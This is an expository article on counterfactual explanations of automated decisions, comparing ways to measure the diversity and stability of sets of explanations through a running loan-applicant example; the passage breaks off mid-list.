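# Diversity and stability in sets of counterfactual explanations

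## Counterfactual explanations and the two demands on a set of them

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different about a case for an automated decision on it to come out otherwise. The idea took its present form in Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which gives the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 a year and would have got one on £45,000. The explanation deliberately leaves out how the model works. A modern model can contain millions of internal numbers, which are very hard to convey to a layperson, but one sentence can describe how a single decision depends on a few facts outside the model.

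Counterfactual explanations also have the advantage of always being true of the model, as Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) point out in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, because they come straight from its output. Many other explanation methods approximate the model with a simpler one and use that to identify which properties of the case weighed most, but the simpler model can misrepresent the original.

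An instance is a case given to the model, and its attributes are its recorded properties, such as income or debt. A counterfactual is an altered version of the instance that receives a different decision from the model. An explanation is one or more counterfactuals shown to a person, and an explainer is the procedure that produces them.

### A lender with two routes to approval

In a simple example, a lender approves an applicant whose income is at least 40 or whose debt is at most 10, both in thousands. Ana has an income of 31 and a debt of 20, and Ben has an income of 30 and a debt of 19. The lender refuses both. Each could have got the loan by meeting either condition, and the table gives the change that each condition requires.

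| Applicant | Income | Debt | Change needed to reach income 40 | Change needed to reach debt 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 31 | 20 | 9 | 10 |
| Ben | 30 | 19 | 10 | 9 |

An explainer that returns the nearest counterfactual, the one requiring the smallest change, gives Ana "income 40" and Ben "debt 10". If they compared letters, they would see that Ana was told to earn more and Ben to pay off debt, although their files differ by only one thousand in each column.

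Both letters are correct. The income route is shorter for any refused applicant whose income and debt add up to more than 50, and the debt route is shorter for anyone below that. Ana's figures add up to 51 and Ben's to 49, so the income route is shorter for her and the debt route for him. The lender does not use this threshold in its decisions.

If the explainer returns both routes, Ana's and Ben's letters both read "income 40, or debt 10". Ana's single counterfactual was a person with income 40 and debt 20, and Ben's was a person with income 30 and debt 10. The gap in income plus the gap in debt puts these two counterfactuals 20 apart. With two options each, every counterfactual on Ana's letter is at a distance of 1 from one on Ben's.

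### Searching for a nearby instance with a different decision

For a rule this simple one can read the nearest counterfactual off the page. For a real model someone has to search for it, and Wachter and colleagues wrote the search as an optimisation problem:

min over x′, max over λ, of: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original instance, x′ is the candidate counterfactual, f(x′) is the model's output for the candidate, and y′ is the output the person wanted. The squared term penalizes any gap between f(x′) and y′, and d measures how far the candidate lies from the original. λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the distance. In practice, one solves for x′, raises λ, and solves again until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

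Ana's case shows why λ has to grow. Score a refusal as 0 and an approval as 1, so that y′ is 1, and let d be the plain sum of changes. With λ at 5, leaving Ana as she is gives a total of 5 (all penalty, no distance), while moving her to income 40 gives 9 (no penalty, all distance). The minimum is Ana unchanged, which doesn't explain the refusal. Once λ passes 9, the minimum jumps to income 40. Real models usually return a graded score, and the optimiser can follow its slope as it does when training a neural network.

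Everything now hangs on d. A thousand of income and a thousand of debt are not obviously the same amount of anything, and Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each attribute by a measure of how much that attribute varies among people in the data:

d(x, x′) = sum over attributes k of |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The median absolute deviation (MAD) of an attribute is the median distance of people's values from the median value. Suppose it were 5 for incomes and 10 for debts among the lender's applicants. Ana's income route would then have a weighted distance of 9/5 = 1.8 and her debt route 10/10 = 1, so she and Ben would both be told "debt 10". But these weights only move the dividing line, which now runs through the point with income 35 and debt 20, and applicants on either side of that point get different letters.

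Wachter and colleagues show how much the choice of distance matters on a small law-school dataset, where a neural network predicts first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance test. For a student with an earlier grade average of 3.7 and a test score of 48, they asked what would have produced an average prediction. The counterfactual included a grade average of −1.6 when the distance ignored the attributes' different scales and race was held to its two recorded values. Under the weighted distance above, the grade average stayed at 3.7 and the test score fell to 32.4. The weighted sum of absolute changes also tends to leave most attributes unchanged, which makes the result easier to put into words.

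A search of this kind can get stuck at a candidate that is better than those near it but not the best overall. The usual remedy is to run the search several times from random starting points and keep the best result. In Ana's case, one run might end at "income 40", at a cost of 9, and another at "debt 10", at a cost of 10. Keeping only the best result would discard "debt 10", the option that would have made her letter match Ben's. Wachter and colleagues remark that the different end points can serve as a diverse set of counterfactuals.

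"Nearby" can be defined more or less strictly. Leofante and Potyka (2023), in *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity*, allow either the smallest distance at which the decision changes or any distance below a chosen threshold. If the threshold allows changes of up to 10, both of Ana's routes qualify, but so do incomes of 40.1, 40.2 and all other figures up to 41, which applicants would not want listed separately. A looser definition produces more options, and someone then has to choose among them.

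### Validity, proximity and sparsity

Nearly all work on the subject uses three measures. Validity is whether the counterfactual changes the decision. For Ana, "income 40" is valid but "income 38" is not. Proximity is how close the counterfactual is to the original instance under the chosen distance, and sparsity is how few attributes it changes. "Income 40" changes one attribute by 9, while "income 40 and debt 10" is also valid but changes two attributes by a total of 19.

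To compare explainers, researchers average these quantities over many people. *RecourseBench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) does this for 27 methods. Its validity score is the share of instances for which a method finds a counterfactual with the wanted decision. Its proximity score is the average straight-line distance, and its sparsity score is the average number of attributes altered; for both, lower is better. Mothilal and colleagues instead define proximity as the negative of the average distance, so higher is better.

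Proximity and sparsity can conflict. On a credit-default dataset with 20 inputs and a simple linear model, Ahmed and colleagues found that a method called PROBE moved people an average distance of 0.199 but changed all 20 inputs. Another method, CoGS, moved them 0.331 and changed only one. Both had perfect validity. PROBE's advice is better by distance, but few applicants would want a list of twenty small changes. Validity also varies. On the same data, the method of Wachter and colleagues succeeded for every applicant when the model was linear, but for only 70 per cent when it was a neural network. These averages come from samples of at most 50 refused instances for each combination of method, model and dataset, so small differences between methods mean little.

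### Who uses the explanations

The obvious reader of a counterfactual explanation is the person the decision was about. Wachter and colleagues list three things this person might want: to understand the decision, to contest it, or to learn what to change to get a better one. Research on the third goal studies recourse, the steps a person can take to get a better decision. In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) tie recourse to actionable attributes, such as income, rather than immutable ones, such as age. They propose that a lender send a refused applicant a list of alternative changes, each sufficient on its own. The options in their invented example include cutting the number of credit cards from five to three or reducing a debt from $3,250 to $1,000.

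Not every valid counterfactual offers recourse. "You would have got the loan if you were younger" may be true of a model, but the applicant can't act on it. Acting on a counterfactual also doesn't guarantee the outcome it describes. It holds the attributes it doesn't mention fixed, whereas a person who changes jobs to earn more may take on debt in the move. It also assumes that the lender will still be using the same model when the person applies again.

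European law has moved some way towards explanations of this form. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. When the dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, the court said in *Automated credit assessment* (2025) that disclosing the algorithm alone would not be enough, and that it could be appropriate to tell the customer to what extent a change in the personal data would have led to a different result.

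Developers and auditors read counterfactuals for other reasons. In the five published examples from the law-school data, the counterfactuals for the two black students changed their race to white, which is direct evidence that the model's predictions depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the things the decision depended on. Microsoft's *Counterfactuals analysis and what-if*, which documents a dashboard built on Mothilal and colleagues' software, recommends counterfactuals for debugging single cases and for checking whether predictions change with gender or ethnicity. Developers and auditors are often more interested in counterfactuals that a person can't act on, such as "if you were younger".

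### Diversity and stability

Most explainers return a single counterfactual, according to Guidotti's survey *Counterfactual Explanations and How to Find Them*. An explainer that returns several needs a principle for choosing them. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) summarize the requirements in the literature for such sets as two properties, diversity and stability, which they state informally and keep separate from the nine axioms behind their theorems. Diversity requires the chosen counterfactuals to differ, for instance by referring to different attributes. Stability requires similar instances to receive similar explanations.

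Diversity concerns the options offered to one person, so Ana's letter is enough to check it. Guidotti gives the example of a customer who is told that a yearly income of $15,000, $15,100 or $14,800 would have changed the outcome. That customer has learned less than one who is told that an income of $15,000, owning a car or paying off other debts would have changed it.

Checking stability means comparing letters to different people, here Ana's and Ben's. Guidotti accordingly classes diversity as a property of explanations and stability as a property of explainers, and limits stability to similar instances with the same decision. If the lender had approved Ben, nobody would expect his letter to resemble Ana's. People seem to take stability for granted. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a loan applicant whose bank advises her to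 raise her account balance to $14,000. She naturally assumes that the bank gives similar advice to others with a similar background, but this can be false when the model is complex.

Many authors call stability "robustness", but Ahmed and colleagues use that word for whether a counterfactual stays valid after the lender retrains the model. With a neural network on German credit data, one method in their comparison, APAS, had a validity of 0.92 under the current model and 0.42 under a model for shifted data. An applicant could therefore spend a year following the advice and still be rejected by the new model. This problem can affect a single applicant when the model changes, whereas stability concerns the counterfactuals that two people receive from the same model.

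Diversity and stability are also independent. If the lender told every refused applicant "income 40, or income 41", the letters would be perfectly stable but not at all diverse. They would also be poor advice for an applicant with an income of 12 and a debt of 11, who only needs to pay off one thousand. Suppose instead that the lender also accepted anyone with a guarantor or five years in the same job. Ana's letter could suggest a higher income or less debt, and Ben's could suggest a guarantor or five years in the same job. Each letter would be diverse, but the letters would not be stable, because Ana and Ben would have no advice in common.

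## Reasons for diversity and ways to measure it

The lender's file on Ana shows her income and debt, but not whether her employer would give her more hours or whether she has savings that could go towards the debt. The lender therefore can't know which of the two routes to a loan she could take, and telling her about both avoids having to guess. Other reasons to offer several options call for different kinds of variety, which matters when measuring diversity.

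### Options for people whose circumstances are unknown

Suppose that half of the refused applicants could raise their income to 40, that half could cut their debt to 10, and that the two abilities are unrelated. A letter that gives only the income option then helps half of its readers, and a letter that gives both helps three quarters. A letter offering "income 40, or income 45" still helps only half, because anyone who can reach 45 can also reach 40. A second option is useful only if it may suit someone who can't use the first. Adding the debt option helps fewer people if those who can't raise their income also tend to be unable to cut their debt, as might be true of someone too ill to work longer hours or save.

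Mothilal and colleagues say a main reason for diversity is that it raises the chance that a person can act on at least one of the counterfactuals. They also draw an analogy with search engines and recommendation systems, where users benefit from varied results.

The lender could instead ask Ana what she is able to change. Mothilal and colleagues also let a person rule out attributes or set limits, such as a highest possible income. But preferences are harder to state than limits. In *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations*, a review of methods that return several counterfactuals, Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues (2023) remark that people may find it difficult to say how sparse an explanation they want. Someone who sees a few explanations side by side can pick one without having to state a preference first.

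Laugel and colleagues add an argument from teaching. Medical students who learned a complex concept through a single analogy ran a high risk of misunderstanding it, and the remedy was to use several carefully chosen analogies. This only loosely supports the case for showing several counterfactuals, since a refused loan applicant wants the loan and isn't studying the model. They also cite more direct evidence from an experiment in which laypeople understood a model's classifications better, and were more satisfied, when they saw several counterfactuals.

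### The choice behind a single answer

An explainer that returns one counterfactual needs a definition of "best". Closeness and sparsity are the usual criteria, and many researchers also want a counterfactual to resemble real cases, which they measure by the density of the data around it. These criteria can conflict. Suppose few of the lender's approved customers earn about 40 and most earn about 55. For Ana, "income 40" is the closest counterfactual, but "income 55" is more typical. An explainer that maximises a weighted sum of the two criteria might return "income 47", which is neither the closest nor the most typical.

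Laugel and colleagues show how much depends on the way an explainer combines its criteria. They trained one model on a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents of points and another on Boston house prices, and picked one instance at random from each. For each instance they looked for counterfactuals that were close to it (in straight-line distance) and lay in a dense region of the other class. They combined these two criteria in ways that published methods already use:

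- a weighted sum of closeness and density;
- the closest candidate in a sufficiently dense region;
- the candidate in the densest region that was still close enough.

They also optimised each criterion on its own. The resulting counterfactuals for a single instance were scattered across the dataset, near different parts of the decision boundary.

The demonstration uses one instance per dataset, which is enough to show that this can happen but not how often. The crescents are clearer evidence than the Boston plot, which reduces many attributes to two dimensions with a technique that distorts distances. A single counterfactual depends on how a designer chose to weigh the criteria, and Laugel and colleagues observe that designers rarely defend that choice. They also doubt that a reader without technical training would notice that a compromise satisfies none of the criteria in full. Several counterfactuals,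 each favouring a different criterion, would at least make the trade-off visible.

### What a developer learns from a second option

Developers use counterfactuals to work out where a model's decision boundary runs, but a single counterfactual reveals little about the boundary's shape. To measure how much a set reveals, Mothilal and colleagues imagine a reader who has seen the original instance and a few counterfactuals, and who guesses the model's decision on any new case from the most similar case already seen. More accurate guesses mean that the set conveys more about the boundary.

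The lender would approve a new applicant with an income of 33 and a debt of 8 because the debt is low. Suppose a reader has seen only Ana (refused) and the counterfactual "income 40" (approved), and guesses from the nearest example. The applicant is 14 away from Ana and 19 away from the counterfactual, so the reader wrongly guesses a refusal. Adding "income 45" does not change the guess, because it is 24 away. Adding "debt 10", which is approved and 4 away, leads the reader to guess correctly.

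Sanderson, Mao and Woo (2025), in *GradCFA*, give the same two reasons for diversity: a better chance that one option suits the user and a better view of the decision boundary. But a set that is good for one purpose may be poor for the other, since developers studying the boundary can also use counterfactuals that nobody could act on.

### Diversity in criteria, in values and in actions

Researchers agree that the counterfactuals in a set should differ, but disagree about in what respects. Laugel and colleagues distinguish diversity in criteria, in attribute values and in actions.

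Diversity in criteria means that the options balance the same criteria differently. Ana might get "income 40" as the closest option and "income 55" as the most typical. Some methods search for all the candidates that can't be improved on one criterion without getting worse on another, and then choose a few of them. Others have the user rank the criteria first.

Counterfactuals are diverse in attribute values when they lie far apart as plotted points. A method can achieve this by dividing the possible cases into regions, such as age groups, and finding one counterfactual in each. It can also include the distance between counterfactuals in its objective, or search repeatedly and exclude anything too close to an earlier result.

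Diversity in actions means that the options require the person to do different things. Usually the options change different attributes, as "income 40" and "debt 10" do, but they can also move the same attribute in opposite directions. Some methods approximate the model with a decision tree, a branching series of questions, and take counterfactuals from different end points of the tree, which the person reaches by different steps.

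Laugel and colleagues argue that diversity can serve unknown needs only if the person can see it. Ana can see that one letter mentions income and the other debt, and she can count how many changes each option requires. She can't see that one counterfactual lies in a denser region of the data than another, and wouldn't know what to do with that information. Diversity in actions meets this condition best. In their view, diversity in values doesn't answer any need users have expressed and serves mainly as a stand-in for diversity in actions, although it can help with debugging. Yet 24 of the 33 methods in their review vary attribute values, including one that also varies criteria, and only six vary actions.

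The argument is persuasive for amounts such as income, where a higher figure usually adds nothing useful to a lower one. It is weaker for categorical attributes such as occupation. If a model would approve a clerk who became either a nurse or an electrician, both options change the same attribute, but they would lead to different lives. So we can't always distinguish values from actions by asking which attribute changed.

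### Measures based on distance

The simplest measure of diversity is the average distance between the options. For a set S of k counterfactuals c₁ to cₖ, Leofante and Potyka call it k-diversity:

k-diversity(S) = 2 / (k(k − 1)) · sum over pairs i < j of d(cᵢ, cⱼ)

The factor in front divides by the number of pairs. Mothilal and colleagues use the same average to evaluate methods, computing it separately for numerical and categorical attributes. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes a variant that counts the pairs that are further apart than a chosen threshold.

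The other common measure uses a determinant. It begins with a table K that has a row and a column for each option, and each entry gives the similarity of two options:

Kᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + d(cᵢ, cⱼ)), and diversity = det K

An option's similarity to itself is 1, so every diagonal entry of the similarity matrix is 1. For two options at a distance d, the determinant is 1 − (1/(1 + d))². It is 0 if the options are identical and rises towards 1 as they move apart and their similarity falls towards 0. The determinant of a larger set also rises towards 1 as all its options move apart, and it is 0 if the set contains a duplicate.

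Mothilal and colleagues introduced this measure to the field, and it is still widely used. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (Asael, Deutch and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with New York property. A pair of flats in Queens, one with two bedrooms and 1,300 square feet and the other with three bedrooms and 1,200 square feet, scores 0.786. A pair consisting of a small Manhattan flat and a three-bedroom house in Brooklyn scores 0.983.

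If we measure Ana's income and debt in units of ten thousand, "income 40" and "income 45" are 0.5 apart, so their similarity is 1/1.5 = 0.67 and the determinant is 1 − 0.44 = 0.56. "Income 40" and "debt 10" are 1.9 apart, because one changes income by 0.9 and the other changes debt by 1. Their similarity is 1/2.9 = 0.34, and the determinant is 0.88.

The order is right, but the first pair scores high for a set with only one useful option. Another such pair, "income 40" and "income 60", is 2.0 apart and has a determinant of 0.89, slightly above that of the two real routes. By distance, the most diverse advice for Ana would be to raise her income to 40 or to 60.

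The determinant also depends on the units. With amounts in thousands, the distances for the first two pairs become 5 and 19, and the determinants become 0.97 and 0.997, so both sets look almost perfectly diverse. Published methods usually rescale each attribute before computing distances, and the choice of rescaling partly determines both the size of the result and the gap between a good set and a bad one.

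### Measures based on which attributes change

If diversity should mean different actions, it seems natural to look at the attributes themselves. Mothilal and colleagues propose count-diversity, the share of attributes on which two options differ, averaged over all pairs:

count-diversity(S) = 2 / (k(k − 1)d) · sum over pairs i < j of (number of attributes on which cᵢ and cⱼ differ)

Here d is the number of attributes. "Income 40" and "debt 10" differ in both income and debt, so they score 1. "Income 40" and "income 45" differ only in income, so they score 0.5. "Income 40" and "income 40.1" also score 0.5, because count-diversity ignores the size of a difference. It also compares the options only with each other, not with the original instance, so it doesn't record what Ana would have to change under each option.

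Overlap measures the extent to which two options change the same attributes. It is the number of attributes that both options change divided by the number that at least one of them changes. It is 1 for two options that change only income and 0 for "income 40" and "debt 10", so a low overlap means high diversity.

In *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions*, Sabu, Suresh and Krishnan (2026) use a count called k_eff for the same purpose. It is the number of distinct sets of changed attributes among the options. Options that change only income give a k_eff of 1, however many there are, and adding "debt 10" raises it to 2.

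k_eff can easily overstate diversity. "Income 40" and "income 40 with debt 19" change different sets of attributes, so their k_eff is 2, even though the second only adds an unnecessary repayment to the first. k_eff can also understate diversity. Suppose another lender approves anyone whose income exceeds their debt by at least 20. Ana could then reach an income of 38 and a debt of 18, mostly by earning more, or an income of 33 and a debt of 13, mostly by repaying. These plans are different, but both change income and debt, so k_eff is 1.

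Angles handle these cases better. Leofante and Potyka treat each option as an arrow from the original instance x to the counterfactual, and compare the directions of two arrows by their cosine distance:

1 − [(c₁ − x) · (c₂ − x)] / (|c₁ − x| · |c₂ − x|)

The dot stands for the scalar product, and the vertical bars for length. The result is 0 when both options point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite. "Income 40" and "income 60" point the same way from Ana, so the result for them is 0 despite the distance between them. The two plans for the second lender are 58 degrees apart. Two options that move the same attribute in opposite directions are as different as possible by this measure, but the same by overlap. Angles still depend on how the attributes are scaled.

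The table gives all the measures for four sets that the original lender could send to Ana. Distances are in units of ten thousand.

| Measure | Income 40, or income 45 | Income 40, or income 60 | Income 40, or income 40 with debt 19 | Income 40, or debt 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance between options | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Determinant | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Count-diversity | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
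| Overlap of changed attributes | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Distinct sets of changed attributes (k_eff) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Angle between changes | 0° | 0° | 6° | 90° |
| Average distance from Ana | 1.15 | 1.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Only the angle and the overlap clearly separate the last set from the other three and also rank the first two sets lowest. Count-diversity separates the last set from the others but doesn't distinguish among those three.

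The measures also give conflicting rankings on larger examples, as in Sabu and colleagues' comparison of several methods on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of borrowers. Their own method gave an average of 2.67 options per person, with a count-diversity of 0.44 and a k_eff of 1.83. A method called MIO gave ten options, with a lower count-diversity of 0.23 but a higher k_eff of 8.62. MIO's options changed many different combinations of attributes but were alike on most attributes, while the other method's options were less alike but often changed the same attributes.

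*DiCoFlex* (2025) measures diversity with hypervolume, a single number for how much space a set of points covers. Images don't have attributes such as income, so *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) measures the diversity of the changes from the original picture to its counterfactuals, much as the angle measure does.

Diversity can also be defined for a single counterfactual. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the average independence of the attributes the counterfactual changes. "Income 40 and debt 10" would score highly if people's incomes were only weakly related to their debts. This score doesn't measure whether a person has a choice. The study also found that automated measures of this sort match people's ratings of explanations only weakly, which is a reason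 for caution about all of them.

### Repetition in larger sets

Ana's lender has two conditions, so any third option after "income 40" and "debt 10" has to repeat one of them with a different figure or combine the two. Real models have more attributes, but they also run out of distinct options eventually. Laugel and colleagues note that a method based on a decision tree can't return more options than the tree has end points. Methods that let the user ask for any number seldom come with a stated limit, and many start to return redundant explanations as the number grows.

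Sabu and colleagues report that LiCE, a method that favours counterfactuals resembling real data, returned ten options per person on Give Me Some Credit and on Adult, a set of census records. On both datasets k_eff was 1.00, which means that all ten options changed the same attributes. On German credit data k_eff was 1.18.

Their own method lets the number of options vary. It draws up to 10,000 candidates for each person, groups similar ones and returns one representative from each group. It returned an average of 4.09 options on Adult, 3.49 on the German data and 2.67 on Give Me Some Credit. The 4.09 options on Adult contained only 2.52 distinct sets of changed attributes.

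The usual measures don't always detect this repetition. Ahmed and colleagues report a "unique fraction", the share of a method's valid counterfactuals that are distinct from each other. All four methods they tested for diversity scored a perfect 1.000. But incomes of 40.1 and 40.2 count as distinct, so a set of nearly identical counterfactuals can get a perfect score and still be useless.

Adding a redundant option can even raise the average distance. "Income 40" and "debt 10" are 1.9 apart. Adding "income 60" raises the average distance between pairs to 2.6, although Ana has gained nothing. The determinant works better here, falling from 0.88 to 0.78. If the third option is "income 45" instead, it falls to 0.49, because that option is more similar to "income 40".

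Adding a counterfactual to a set, even a useful one, can never raise the determinant, so the comparison is fair only between sets of the same size. A set with one counterfactual has a determinant of 1, the highest possible score. *DCFO* (2025), which explains why an algorithm has flagged a record as an outlier, avoids this problem by giving a score of zero to any method that fails to find several counterfactuals.

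### The pull between diversity and proximity

Options that are all very close to a person can't be very far from each other. To get from one counterfactual to another, one can always go by way of the original instance, so the distance between them is at most the sum of their distances from the instance. Averaged over a whole set, this gives a ceiling:

k-diversity(S) ≤ 2 · (average distance of the options from the instance)

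Ana's two routes lie 0.9 and 1.0 away from her and 1.9 from each other, which is the ceiling. When distance is a plain sum of changes, options that change separate attributes always reach the ceiling. "Income 40" and "income 60" are slightly further apart, at 2.0, but on average they are twice as far from Ana as the first pair, so they reach only about half of their ceiling.

So there are two ways to increase diversity. One is to replace an option with an equally close one in another direction, with little or no loss of proximity. The other is to move the options further out, which is the only way left once a set has used up the nearby directions. The applicant with an income of 12 and a debt of 11 has only one nearby direction, which is to pay off one thousand of debt, because the other route requires 28 thousand more in income. Adding that route raises the average distance of the options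 from 0.1 to 1.45, and few people in this position would want it.

The tests by Ahmed and colleagues on German credit data show a trade-off between diversity and closeness to the applicant, though not in every case. With a neural network as the model, the four methods ranked in the same order by distance between options as by distance from the applicant. Leofante and Potyka's method had the lowest values, with 0.263 between options and 0.227 from the applicant. DiCE, the method of Mothilal and colleagues, had the highest, with 1.073 and 1.104. DiCE's options were about four times as far apart but nearly five times as far from the applicant, so they were no more diverse relative to that distance.

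With a linear model, the order of the other three methods reversed, and CEMSP, whose options were furthest apart, also had the options closest to the applicants. However, CEMSP found valid counterfactuals for only 38 per cent of the applicants, who may have been easier cases. Ahmed and colleagues report both distances so that readers can recognise sets that are diverse but require too much change.

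The way a method picks its candidates can also make the options similar to one another. In the outlier study, the ten closest counterfactuals from the BayCon method were the least diverse of all the sets compared, and a random selection from the same method was more diverse. *ExDBSCAN* (2026), which covers counterfactuals that would move a record into a different cluster, found that one method with no mechanism for diversity often returned minor variations on a single path. Leofante and Potyka's method ends by moving each option as far back towards the instance as the decision boundary allows, and they suspect that this also brings the options closer together.

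Greater diversity can reduce realism as well as proximity. MIO is LiCE without the requirement that counterfactuals resemble real data. On Give Me Some Credit, dropping the requirement raised k_eff from 1.00 to 8.62, but the options became much less plausible under a model of the approved cases. Because a person may choose any option in a set, Sabu and colleagues report the plausibility of the least plausible one as well as the average. The same reasoning applies to cost, because an average can hide one option that nobody could carry out.

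Many methods deal with the pull by giving each goal a weight. Asael and colleagues use the score

score = w₁ · det K − w₂ · (average distance from the instance)

with weights of 2/3 and 1/3, which they describe as a standard choice. For Ana it works as one would hope. The two real routes score 0.27, while "income 40, or income 45" and "income 40, or income 60" both score slightly below zero. For the applicant with an income of 12 and a debt of 11, it doesn't. The two real routes score 0.14, but "debt 10, or debt 0" scores 0.30. The second option is close enough to cost little and far enough from the first to count as diverse, yet it only tells the applicant to pay off more than necessary.

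The two parts of the score are also on different scales, because the determinant can't exceed 1 while distance has no upper limit. In Asael and colleagues' property example, a set of three counterfactuals has a determinant of 0.88 and an average distance of 5.72. Raising the determinant to 1 would improve the score as much as reducing the average distance by just 0.24.

Sanderson and colleagues let users set the weights, but people find this kind of preference hard to state. If the designer sets them instead, a form of the difficulty that Laugel and colleagues found with single counterfactuals remains. The applicant sees several options, but the designer has still decided how much closeness to give up for variety.

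## Reasons for stability and ways to measure it

Anyone who wants to measure stability has to decide how close two files must be before their letters should match.

### Why similar people should get similar advice

In *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021) describe a bank that refuses two applicants with similar finances. The bank tells one that a slightly higher monthly income would be enough for approval and the other that it would take a much higher income and other changes, though nothing in their files explains the difference. Artelt and colleagues consider this unfair, particularly when one person's changes are much harder to make than the other's.

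The same thing can happen to one person over time. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2023) point out in *Flexible and Robust Counterfactual Explanations with Minimal Satisfiable Perturbations* that people may work towards one counterfactual and then receive a very different one. Suppose Ben follows the advice "debt 10" and repays two thousand, and his income happens to rise by four thousand in the same year. His file now shows an income of 34 and a debt of 17, so the income route is now shorter. If he applies again, his new letter will read "income 40". His repayments still count, because "debt 10" would still get him the loan, but he can't learn that from the new letter.

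Errors in the data are another reason to want stability. Lenders record people's circumstances with limited precision, and Hancox-Li (2020), in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, argues that this uncertainty should not drastically affect an explanation. If the lender had averaged Ana's pay over a different twelve months and got 29.9 instead of 31, her letter would have read "debt 10".

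Hancox-Li also observes that people who have been denied something, such as a higher credit limit, are likely to take the explanation as a justification. We expect a justification to rest on a real pattern, for example that people who repaid past loans on time tend to repay the next one. We also expect similar cases to have similar explanations. If Ana and Ben are similar applicants, it seems odd to refuse Ana because of her low income and Ben because of his debt.

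Hancox-Li's examples are methods that score how much each attribute contributed to a decision. The argument is weaker for counterfactuals, because Ana's and Ben's letters are both true and neither says its reason is the only one. Hancox-Li also accepts that stability may not matter to a developer who only wants to understand the mathematics of the current model.

Guidotti and Ruggieri (2018) argue in *Assessing the Stability of Interpretable Models* that stability matters for accountability. An organisation that explains a complex model through a simpler one must give an outside inspector a satisfactory answer, which is difficult if the simpler model depends on chance. Guidotti and Ruggieri trained decision trees, sets of rules and linear models 50 times each on different portions of ten datasets, and compared which attributes the models used. Linear models were the most consistent but the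 least accurate, while decision trees were more accurate but varied the most.

They did not study counterfactuals, but the same problem can affect explainers that approximate a model with a decision tree and take counterfactuals from the tree. A tree grown from a different sample may use different attributes, and the applicant would then get different advice even though the original model had not changed.

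Many authors add that users lose trust in an explainer whose explanations are erratic. This is plausible, but the survey *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (Jiang, Leofante et al., 2024) found that none of the studies it reviewed had tested this with users. Unstable explainers can also make comparisons between groups of people misleading.

### Instability from the search and from the model

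Some instability comes from the explainer. Wang and colleagues list sources of randomness in the search: starting points, samples around the instance, and selection in evolutionary algorithms. Settings such as the step size or the stopping rule also affect where a search ends. A randomized explainer can produce two different letters from Ana's unchanged file, so running it twice on the same file is a simple test. Fixing the random numbers makes Ana's letter repeatable, but it doesn't guarantee that Ben gets a similar one, because his search starts from a different file and may end somewhere else.

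A better search can remove this kind of instability, but it can't make Ana's and Ben's letters match, because each letter already gives the nearest counterfactual and the two routes are almost equally long. Leofante and Potyka describe the general case, in which an instance lies between two parts of the decision boundary and a tiny change to the instance switches which part is nearer.

*Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) includes a diagram of three instances, a, b and c, that lie close together but have very different counterfactuals, for reasons unrelated to any fault in the explainer. The counterfactuals of a and b differ because the two instances are close to different borders, as Ana and Ben are. Those of a and c differ because the model itself behaves erratically in that area.

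Laugel and colleagues conclude that a poor stability score may show only that the decision boundary varies near the instance. A score computed from the explanations alone can't show whether the cause is an unreliable search, an erratic model or an ordinary border between two routes. An unreliable search needs improving, while an erratic model may need retraining. For Ana and Ben, the remedy is to put both routes in each letter.

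### Measures for single counterfactuals

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, state the basic requirement as "similar inputs should give rise to similar explanations" and report that existing methods did badly on it. Their measure compares how much the explanation changes with how much the input changes. Laugel and colleagues apply it to counterfactuals:

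L(x) = max over x′ near x of |E(x) − E(x′)| / |x − x′|

Here E(x) is the counterfactual for x, and "near" means within a chosen radius. Ana's and Ben's files are 2 apart and their single counterfactuals are 20 apart, so the ratio is 10. For an applicant with Ana's income and a debt of 21, the counterfactual would be an income of 40 and a debt of 21. This applicant's file and counterfactual are each 1 away from Ana's, so the ratio is 1.

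The ratio can become arbitrarily large near the line where the shorter route switches. Two applicants with a debt of 20 and incomes of 30.05 and 29.95 are 0.1 apart, but their counterfactuals are still about 20 apart, so the ratio is about 200. In practice, the maximum is taken over the people in a dataset, so it depends heavily on whether two of them are close together but on opposite sides of that line.

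Artelt and colleagues use an average instead of a maximum. They add random noise to the instance, compute a new counterfactual, and take the expected distance between the old counterfactual and the new one:

instability(x) = expected value of d(E(x), E(x̃)), where x̃ is x with noise added

Suppose the noise changes Ana's income and debt independently by up to 2 thousand in either direction, with every value equally likely. In 72 per cent of cases, the income route stays shorter and her counterfactual moves by at most 2. In the other 28 per cent, her letter switches to "debt 10" and the counterfactual moves by about 20. The expected distance is 6.3. For an applicant with an income of 35 and a debt of 25, noise of this size cannot switch the route, and the expected distance is 1.

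An average of 6.3 matches neither of Ana's possible outcomes, but unlike the ratio, it accounts for how likely the switch is.

The result depends on the noise. Artelt and colleagues consider three kinds:

- normally distributed noise, which is occasionally very large;
- uniform noise with a fixed limit, as in Ana's example;
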